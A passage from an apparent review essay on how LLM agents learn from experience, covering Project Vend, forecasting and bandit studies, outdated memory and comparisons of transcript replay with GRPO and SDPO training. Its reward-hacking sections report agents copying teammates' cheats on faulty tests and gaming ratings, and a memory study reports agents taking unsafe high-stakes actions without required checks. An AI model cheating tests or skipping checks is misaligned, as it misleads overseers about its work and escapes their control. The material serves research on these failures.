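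Correcting Claudius did not have a lasting effect either. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes".

Claudius did adapt to some things. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, other orders followed, and Claudius started to treat "specialty metal items" as a line of business. When another employee suggested taking pre-orders, it launched a service for them. In both cases, customers told Claudius directly what they wanted, so it didn't have to infer this from its sales.

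Business was much better by December, when Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report under the same title, described phase two. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and Claudius had machines in New York and London as well as San Francisco. But people had made most of the changes that might explain this:

- They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.
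- They made the inventory system display what Claudius had paid for each item.
- They added a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering.
- They rewrote its instructions and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. The comparison is fair, but the team around the agent supplied that memory by noticing that Claudius quoted prices too quickly and writing the rule. Very little of the improvement therefore came from Claudius acquiring expertise specific to its environment.

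The team also had trouble telling causes apart, because it kept changing the set-up while the shop was running. For example, after it gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Employees were also getting tired of pestering Claudius for deals, which would have helped the figures regardless of the team's changes.

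Claudius remained easy to persuade after every change. It offered a customer a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and accepted an unsupported claim about the result of a vote. The *Wall Street Journal* tested both the old and the new set-up in its newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists there persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

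### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs has since opened a full shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the hours and chose the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

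One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

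Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts is very clear feedback, so Luna's problem was retrieving it. Some of the agents in Continual-ARC had the same problem.

It is harder to tell whether Luna is learning to run a shop. It had made no profit by August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a September article in SFGate, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. New shops with human managers often lose money too, and there is no second shop to compare this one with. A few months of losses can show that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the stock, the prices or the location.

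### Three months of news

Delay causes less confusion in forecasting than in running a shop. A forecast may take weeks to resolve, but the forecaster then knows which forecast the outcome belongs to. Unlike a shopkeeper, the forecaster also can't change the outcome.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) replayed the news from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026 to agents whose training had ended before that period. The agents had 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles, all open from the first day. On each simulated day, an agent could search articles published up to that date, revise any forecast, and move on to the next day. After a question's date passed, the correct answer appeared in the agent's file.

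Agents had to think of the possible answers themselves and give each a probability. Their *Brier skill score* on a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in those probabilities. A forecaster who gives the right answer 60% and a wrong one 40% is off by 0.4 on each, and scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.68. A forecaster scores 1 for giving the right answer 100%, −1 for giving a wrong answer 100%, and 0 for making no forecast.

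GPT-5.5 did best. Its accuracy rose throughout, and by the end its top answer was right on 24.8% of questions. But forecasting gets easier as an event approaches and more news comes out. When the researchers withheld new articles, GPT-5.5 reached only 17.9%, so fresh news accounts for a good part of its final accuracy.

The main experiments don't show that resolved questions improved later forecasts. All three models that Goel and colleagues tested without memory did worse, but the agents had stored the results of resolved questions, facts from their searches, and summaries of their earlier reasoning in memory, and any of these could have helped. A cleaner test would ask two copies of an agent new questions at the end of March. Both would have read the same news, but only one would have seen its scores.

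Two other results suggest that the agents learned little from their scores. In one experiment, every agent began with the poor forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents found out as questions resolved that they were scoring below zero. Most of them improved, but none got its average up to zero, which it would have had by making no forecasts at all. Simply lowering every probability would have brought the score on the remaining questions close to zero. (The average also includes questions that had already gone badly, so the agents couldn't repair all of the damage.)

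In the other, a fresh GPT-5.5 answered each question separately, one day before it resolved. It was right 31.2% of the time, 6.4 percentage points more than the agent that had followed the news for three months. The fresh agent had no earlier forecasts to stick to and could work on one question at a time, and the experiment doesn't separate these two advantages. Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat reasons and lessons from their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

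The agents had enough feedback to learn general lessons, such as whether they were overconfident overall. By the standard used for the sales pitches, a forecaster that is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be 75% sure needs about 70 resolved forecasts at that confidence level to detect the problem, which is feasible with 330 questions. This lesson would have been useful to GPT-5.5, which had given the wrong answer a probability of at least one half in 27.4% of its errors. But a forecaster would have to wait years to learn whether it is too confident about a narrower topic, such as elections in one country.

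### Choosing under chance

In a multi-armed bandit, feedback is immediate but noisy, which isolates the problem of choosing what to try. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, in more than 60% of the 500-round runs, GPT-4 had unlucky results from the best button early on and never chose it again.

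Only one of the tested set-ups explored well: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average reward. Without the summary, it failed. Sample size was a problem here too, because rewards over 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds were too noisy to distinguish good methods from bad ones. The researchers therefore counted the runs in which a model permanently stopped pressing the best button.

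Later studies found the same early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a task to. They usually settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models a choice between two planets. When both planets gave rewards equally often, the models at their least random settings still chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs.

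Stubbornness isn't always expensive, though. It cost Wang and colleagues' models nothing when the planets were equal. When one paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 won about 73 and 74 times in 100 rounds, and a player who always chose the better planet would average 75. A difference that large shows up before an agent has had time to settle on the wrong option. (These models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.)

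Prior knowledge can keep an agent from trying its other options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options and varied only their names. *Regret* here is the share of the possible reward that a model lost, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of about 0.15, the same as a standard bandit algorithm. A farming version gave the name "Productive Grassland" to the field with the lowest yield. The regret of a third model, OLMo-3.1-32B, rose to 0.97, while Gemini's stayed at 0.15. Rewards in this comparison had no noise, so trying each field once would have revealed the best one.

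### Whether reasoning and newer models help

Reasoning at length improves how a model interprets evidence more than how it gathers evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two skills using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to identify the 90% button. People chose correctly in about 61% of games, while perfect play would be correct in 67.8%.

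The researchers calculated how much each player lost by pressing the wrong buttons and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion. Extended reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from wrong button presses by only 3.0. Several models then drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Too little exploration alone doesn't explain this gap, because the best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely.

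*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a task closer to real work. Five leading models chose batches of experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis, with results taken from seven existing datasets. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning and tried to act on it, but mostly chose experiments close to ones already in their context. They also shifted their beliefs further than new results justified. No setup clearly beat the average statistical method across all the datasets.

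Knowing some chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the uncertainty ranged from a slight harm to a gain of more than two and a half batches. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided one chemical component that belonged to the best answer. A statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate partly helped the models explore, and removing the history of past results from the context restored exploration. This is a problem for agents that learn through their context, because the record they learn from also seems to keep them close to what they have already tried.

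In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts and their rewards, then flipped, randomised or removed the rewards. The models still improved almost as much on all four benchmarks, and scrambled attempts worked about as well as real ones. An agent may therefore beat its stateless baseline without learning anything from its outcomes. A control with false outcomes would reveal this, but few of the studies in the earlier sections had one. However, the finding concerns raw records and wouldn't explain the database agents' gains, which depended on specific facts about columns.

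Training agents to succeed at tasks may make them worse at exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested agents that could explore an environment freely before receiving a task. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the things worth discovering before reinforcement learning on tasks, and 18.8% afterward.

The models in these studies still explore too little when outcomes are noisy or there are many options, and the evidence from Akke and colleagues is recent enough to take seriously. None of the studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra explored efficiently enough to finish nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, but in those games one observation can settle a question. For now, a harness can let a bandit algorithm choose among the options, as CASCADE does. The models Akke and colleagues tested could consult such an algorithm, but they explored less than it would have alone.

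## Changed rules and misleading feedback

Late and noisy outcomes slow an agent's learning. An agent's memory can also hold false lessons, which may make it perform worse than an agent with no memory. A lesson can be false because the environment has changed since the agent learned it, or because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing from the start.

### A tool that stops working

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from outdated memories by running a simulated agent through 160 tasks in four stages of 40. The agent chose a tool for each task, and its memory recorded which tool had worked for which type of task. These records stayed accurate through the first two stages, but the third stage reversed the rules without any visible sign. A second version of the test used real programs and files. In a separate test, a language model answered questions about facts after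 later statements had replaced some of them.

The first two columns of the table give success rates after the reversal, and the third gives the share of fact questions answered correctly.

| What the memory keeps | Simulated tools | Real files | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.309 | 0.298 | – |
| Every entry | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| The latest entry on each subject | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
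| Everything, until a failure clears it | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.580 |
| TEPA's active entries | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

Keeping every entry was worse than having no memory because the agent kept choosing a tool that no longer worked. Keeping only the latest entry didn't help, because this system saved an entry only after a success. The agent read that the old tool worked, used it, failed and saved nothing, so the outdated entry remained the latest. Keeping only the latest entry tied for first on the fact questions, where the environment stated each new fact. Agents had a harder task after the database migration in Continual Learning Bench, because they learned only that an answer was wrong.

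TEPA can retire an entry before it has a replacement. It estimates an entry's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where *s* is the number of outcomes that support the entry and *f* is the number that conflict with it. It retires the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the success rate over recent outcomes falls below 0.34. The recent rate matters most for a well-established entry. A tool that had worked 40 times would have to fail 95 times before the overall estimate fell below 0.3, but two failures in the last three attempts would bring the recent rate below 0.34. TEPA archives retired entries and can reinstate them if the old rule returns. After the reversal, TEPA scored 0.950 with retirement and 0.211 without it.

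Simple programs made the choices in the tool tests, whereas a language model might notice repeated failures and try something else. Retiring old entries can't explain all of TEPA's lead, because an agent that cleared its memory at exactly the right moment scored only 0.812. Keeping entries that were still true may also have helped. TEPA relies on labels that show which entries are about the same subject, and its score fell to 0.777 when the researchers corrupted 20% of them. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040, half the score of an agent that kept every entry.

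### How often agents follow a bad memory

According to Zhou and colleagues, memory also does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that a search retrieves an outdated entry, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the entries that are still true. If an agent retrieves an outdated entry on half its tasks and follows it 65% of the time, outdated entries spoil about a third of its work, and the benefit of the true entries has to offset that loss.

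A value of 65% is realistic for some models. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave five small and mid-sized models plausible but wrong memories on WebArena. The models followed the bad advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks. The rate varied little between models, but the cost varied a lot. On the tasks where it complied, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while that of the much weaker Gemma-4-E4B fell from 23.4% to 21.3%. A better agent has more to lose. (The researchers chose 77 tasks on which memory had already changed the result for one of two Qwen models, so the losses are probably larger than on ordinary tasks.)

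Saved procedures also fail more often when a website changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) reports that agents using one method of learning skills completed 53.65% of tasks on the original sites and 15.79% after changes that affected how the skills ran. Across methods, the share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.83% to 27.60%. The changed sites may also have been harder for an agent without skills, so outdated skills may not explain the whole drop.

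A failed call at least alerts the agent, but other changes make a note false without contradicting it. If a user moves house, for example, the agent's notes about nearby restaurants and the user's commute may be out of date, even though nobody has mentioned either. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such implications. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that the best models score about 55% at noticing that a memory is no longer valid.

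Researchers have worked much more on collecting memories than on removing them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving it and 200 with writing it, but only 87 with validating it, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rollback, which means undoing what an agent did because of a bad record. (One work can count in several categories.) None of them reports how well rollback works after a memory has become corrupted. The survey deliberately included searches for work on correction and deletion, so the true imbalance may be greater. But the imbalance is shrinking, as the share of works on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

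### Copying stored mistakes

Even in a stable environment, an agent can fill its memory with its own errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. Each agent retrieved similar past cases to use as examples, and the researchers varied which new cases it could save.

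| New cases saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. If the agent copied a wrong answer and saved the result, it had two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored answers with correct ones, its performance improved immediately.

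These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models still copy errors. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-Next correct rules, wrong rules or no rules for 30 tasks in AppWorld. The model completed 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong rules. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is one task, so bad advice did little direct damage in this test.

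Wang and colleagues are more worried about what happens after an agent follows a wrong rule. The agent leaves a record of what it did, and if it later draws lessons from that record, it may derive the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. In most of the settings they checked, lessons descended from a harmful one were more likely to be harmful. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks could produce both the original harmful lessons and the later ones.

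An agent can also misinterpret a correct rejection. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent may decide that it did the steps in the wrong order, and save advice to retry the forbidden payment with the steps reordered.

Repeatedly rewriting notes makes this worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent without memory averaged 58.5% on 33 tasks it could already solve. With notes that a model repeatedly consolidated, it averaged 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. This choice of tasks favours the agent without memory, but wouldn't explain the decline between the first round and the tenth. Stronger agents that managed their own notes improved at first, then fell back to about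 where they had started, or below.

### When the check rewards cheating

The agents in these experiments made honest mistakes, but an agent can also get a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is measured, which is called *reward hacking*. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn this from each other. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer.

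Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed, and each has some effect of its own. When lone agents were shown a working cheat without being told where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. When lone agents saw no cheat but were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this.

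When a cheat was rejected, the record no longer suggested that cheating was allowed, but it still showed agents how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Honest failures could also encourage cheating. After seeing six teammates submit correct code and fail, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

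This feedback was fast and clear, but it was wrong every time, which makes the environment wicked in Hogarth's sense. Like the physician who spread typhoid, an agent that tracked how often its lessons succeeded would find its method confirmed every time. After ten passes, TEPA's formula would rate the cheat as 92% reliable. An evaluator who measured the agent's gain with the same faulty tests would conclude that it had become an expert. The comparison with the physician is imperfect, though, because he didn't know what he was doing wrong, while the agents had the rule against cheating in their instructions.

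Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the setting.

The habit of cheating also carried over only weakly through written notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

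A lone agent can develop a similar habit from its own rewards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that some agents began to game their ratings after accumulating memories of past successes and failures, and that the change could come suddenly after a particular incident. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how the agent saves highly rated episodes, retrieves them when a situation looks similar, and gradually turns what worked once into a general strategy.

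### A sound lesson in the wrong place

Accurate feedback can lead to the same result. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models small repair jobs in which the program was correct and its test was out of date. The right fix was to update the test, and the agents often wrote notes telling themselves to do so whenever a test disagreed with a program they couldn't change. After ten such jobs, the agents worked on problems from the benchmark family Vaid used, where the tests conflicted with the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of these problems with its notes and 29% without them. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

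These agents wrote their notes after ten successful repairs, while Vaid's agents wrote theirs after a single problem. That may explain why these agents' notes had so much more influence.

In another experiment, a user told the agent during a minor clean-up that it needn't keep asking for confirmation. Agents turned this into general rules, and 93% of their 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. Sonnet 4.6 took fewer than 1% of simulated high-stakes actions without a necessary check when it had no memory, but between 66% and 81% when it had its notes. It usually did better with the raw transcript than with notes, because the transcript showed the original situation, but it still took many more unsafe actions than with no memory.

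In Hogarth's terms, the agent learned the lesson in a setting that didn't match the one where the lesson was applied. Its experience was accurate but came only from cases in which the lesson was right.

### Which remedies work

**Dates and sources** help an agent investigate a note, but the agent can't tell from a date whether the note is still true. In the tool test, preferring recent memories left the score near 0.21 after the reversal. Sources are more useful because they connect notes to each other. *PACMI* (2026) uses them to find notes that depend on an invalidated note, and keeps the outdated ones as history. However, labels help only if they are informative. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, marking notes made no difference because the marks didn't correlate with whether the notes were true.

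**Retesting before use** suits lessons that are easy to check, such as a saved program or the name of a column. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes comparing the conditions a saved skill depends on, such as a web address or a login method, with the current environment. Its benchmark also includes harmless changes, since an agent that treats every skill as unreliable after every update gains little from saving them.

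A fuller version of TEPA tries each new entry on three tasks before relying on it: one where it should help, one where it shouldn't apply and one on an unrelated subject. On a series of changing user preferences, adding such trials to the latest-entry method raised its score from 0.686 to 0.863, and the fuller TEPA reached 0.910. But an agent with no memory did just as well as TEPA there, so the trials prevented harm without making memory better than having none. Retesting also wouldn't catch Vaid's cheats, which passed the faulty test every time.

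**Expiry** saves space more than it improves accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the hospital agent had seldom used, its memory shrank from 1,012 records to 302 and its accuracy stayed at 39%. Deleting seldom-used records won't remove an outdated lesson about a common task, because the agent uses that lesson constantly. Clearing the whole memory after a failure worked much better in the tool test, but it is practical only where the agent can quickly relearn what it lost.

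Wang and colleagues take expiry further by having their agent discard its advice after each task. The agent keeps records of its attempts and writes new advice for a task when that seems useful. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% when it only retrieved old attempts and 49.0% when it retrieved saved lessons. This supports Kumar's view that an agent should wait for a question before deciding what matters in its logs. However, all the models were open and moderately capable, and Claude Opus 5 gained a great deal from saved notes on the review database.

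**An independent check of success** has the strongest supporting evidence, provided the check is accurate. Xiong and colleagues used each judge both to admit new records and to delete those that had led to poor results. On network attacks, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the reliable judge but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the unreliable one. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen an agent's lessons before they were saved, which raised success on a shopping benchmark from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding screened lessons to the agent that discards its advice lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

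Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This follows from the results, but the experiments didn't try it. They also didn't try removing rejected cheats from the record, which would take away the method of cheating as well as the permission to cheat.

**Human review** has only indirect support from Xiong and colleagues, who describe their strict judge as human evaluation but simulated it by comparing answers with the correct ones. Their results therefore show what a perfect reviewer could achieve. A person reading notes would have a harder job. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how much harm it did, and concluded that checking the text alone isn't enough. A reviewer could also compare the note with the session it came from, as the dreaming model did when it corrected Claude's false note about Mount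 Moon, and then test how the agent behaves when it uses the note.

The timing of a correction also mattered in Vaid's experiments. After an honest agent warned its teammates, 20% of them still cheated if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

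## Fixed and updated weights compared in the same environments

Almost every agent described so far has kept its experience as text, and several went wrong because the text was false, too general or never read. Updating the weights instead worked in Continual-ARC, but there a small model had a stronger one to imitate. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared text with weight updates in agents that could learn only from their own attempts.

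### Scoring before learning

The team, mostly at Apple, used Qwen3.5-9B, the same small open model that struggled in Continual-ARC. It worked on 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library for scientific data;
- 21 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps, mostly to do with files;
- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in ScienceWorld's simulated laboratory;
- 44 faulty queries to repair in one financial database.

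Each task came up once, and the researchers repeated the whole sequence in five random orders. The agent made 16 separate attempts at a task, all with the same context and weights, and its score was the share that succeeded. Only then could it learn from the results. It made one or two more rounds of 16 attempts at the same task, which didn't count towards the score, and moved on. The scores therefore measure what earlier tasks contributed to a new one. (The AppWorld tasks come closest to repetition, since they are seven tasks in three variants each.)

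All these attempts make learning much easier than it would be in a job, where an employee's agent usually gets one attempt at a task. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts.

### Transcripts, GRPO and SDPO

The agents that learned through text replayed old transcripts, with no notes or summaries. Their context had room for about 76,000 tokens of transcripts, so each agent needed a rule for choosing which ones to keep. Some saved the best attempt from every round even if it had failed, while others saved only successes, at most one per task. When the space ran out, some dropped the oldest transcripts and others stopped adding new ones. Combining these choices gives four replay policies, and the best one saved only successes and stopped adding transcripts when the space ran out.

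The agents that learned through weight updates trained an adapter, as in Continual-ARC, and left the original model unchanged. They used one of two methods.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the round. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. When all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. JitRL also uses advantages, but it applies them to the model's output probabilities without changing its weights.

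*Self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO) trains a model, the student, using a second copy of it as the teacher. The teacher receives the student's input, plus a successful attempt from the same round or, if there was none, the feedback on the student's attempt. It computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's output, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher's only advantage over the student is the extra information. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a round in which every attempt failed.

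### What each method added

The table gives average success rates. The replay columns use the policy that did best overall.

| Environment | Stateless | GRPO | Replay | Replay and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

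Replay added 20.6 percentage points to the stateless baseline, and GRPO added 8.2. Even the worst replay policy reached 43.5%, well ahead of GRPO alone. Replay also worked with few transcripts. In the code repository, where transcripts are long, an agent that saved the best attempt from each round until it ran out of room could fit only about three tasks, yet it succeeded 35.6% of the time.

The case for using both is weaker than the averages suggest. Adding GRPO to the best replay policy gained 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two averages, and success on the apps fell. Under three of the four policies, the combination won 13 or 14 of 20 comparisons on the same tasks in the same order. Two equally good methods would produce a result of 13 wins or better about one time in eight. Under the fourth policy, GRPO won all 20 comparisons and added 6.3 points, but this was the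 worst policy to begin with. GRPO brought it to 49.8%, about where the best policy already was without any training. (In two further environments, which the researchers tested in a single order, adding GRPO to replay gained 6.4 and 4.3 points.)

SDPO alone averaged 27.1%, slightly below the baseline, and lowered success on the apps from 57.7% to 44.8%. Adding it to replay helped under two policies and hurt under the other two. GRPO took eight training steps per task and SDPO only three, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

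The database gave the smallest gains from replay. An agent that saved failures as well as successes and dropped the oldest transcripts scored 28.5%, the same as with no memory. On the product-review database, the same undocumented conventions affected one question after another, whereas each task here is to repair a different query, and knowing how the database is organised may not help much in finding what is wrong with the next one. The database was also the only environment where GRPO alone did slightly better than the best replay policy. Its 44 tasks gave GRPO about twice as much to train on as in the other environments.

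Some of the gain in the xarray code repository didn't depend on knowledge of the repository. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the transcripts that agents had saved in each of the other three environments and gave them to the original model while it fixed bugs. All of them raised its success rate, even those from the laboratory. The same experiment on the apps lowered success. The transcripts may have helped in the repository because many stateless attempts there ran out of turns before submitting anything, and any successful transcript shows the useful habit of carrying a task through to the end.

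### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With replay, agents stopped looking up things they had already seen. On the apps, they soon read almost none of the documentation. They also searched the code less and looked around the laboratory less. Even their successful attempts took fewer turns than the baseline's.

But they also skipped steps specific to the current task. In the database, agents with replay increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. On the last task of one sequence, agents with replay didn't run a query before submitting in any of their 16 attempts, while the stateless agent did in every attempt.

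Agents that combined replay with GRPO still made few lookups, but they checked their work more. In the database, their querying fell at first and then recovered. In the code repository, they more often ran the same test before and after an edit. One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill among the user and three roommates. An agent with replay alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. An agent with both replay and GRPO calculated the correct share of $29.75 and read back all three requests before submitting. On this task, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded with replay alone and all 16 succeeded with both.

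Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a transcript encourages shortcuts and that GRPO corrects the ones that lose reward. This is plausible, but they neither forced nor prevented checking, so they can't say how much the checks contributed. In the electricity task, nine of the 16 successful attempts got the bill right without looking at the final state. Checking also helps only an agent that can recognise a wrong answer. On another database task, every attempt with replay and GRPO ran a query before submitting, but only two succeeded. In the attempt the paper shows, the agent ran its faulty query, got a plausible total of 9 and submitted the query unchanged.

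The results come from one small model with extended reasoning turned off, tested on sequences of 21 to 44 tasks. A stronger model might need less training to remember to check, or benefit more from written notes than from raw transcripts. Longer sequences would provide more data for training, and replay would cover a smaller share of the agent's past.

The agents also received a verdict on every attempt, which few workplaces could supply. The verdicts were mostly reliable, but one database task required rows in an order that the instructions didn't mention. In another task, agents had to measure the melting point of chocolate and choose a box based on whether it was above −10°C. Four attempts under different methods measured 10, 33, 54 and 161 degrees, and all four passed because every reading was above the threshold. GRPO reinforces whatever passes. If the grader had a flaw like the faulty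 test in Vaid's experiments, GRPO would train agents to exploit it, and that behavior would be stored in the weights rather than in a note that someone could find and delete.

### Where training won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on a different kind of task. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow several rules at once while another model tried to persuade it to break one, adapting its messages to the agent's replies. The agent faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and each scenario had its own combination of rules.

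| Method | Unseen scenarios | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Two standard reinforcement learning methods | 37.0% and 37.6% | 43.9% and 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the first column is a better measure of learning. In that column, SDPO still did more than twice as well as feedback in context.

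Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent in a code repository can use facts, such as where a function is. In the rule-following task, every scenario had new rules, so there was little to look up. A habit of sticking to the rules under pressure could carry over, but it may be easier to train than to write down.

Fallah and colleagues also provided less information for in-context learning than Mirtaheri and colleagues did. Their context held at most 20,000 tokens of feedback and left out the agent's own earlier responses, but it included the messages designed to mislead the agent, along with an instruction not to obey them. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed almost four times as many tokens and kept whole attempts, including the actions that had worked.

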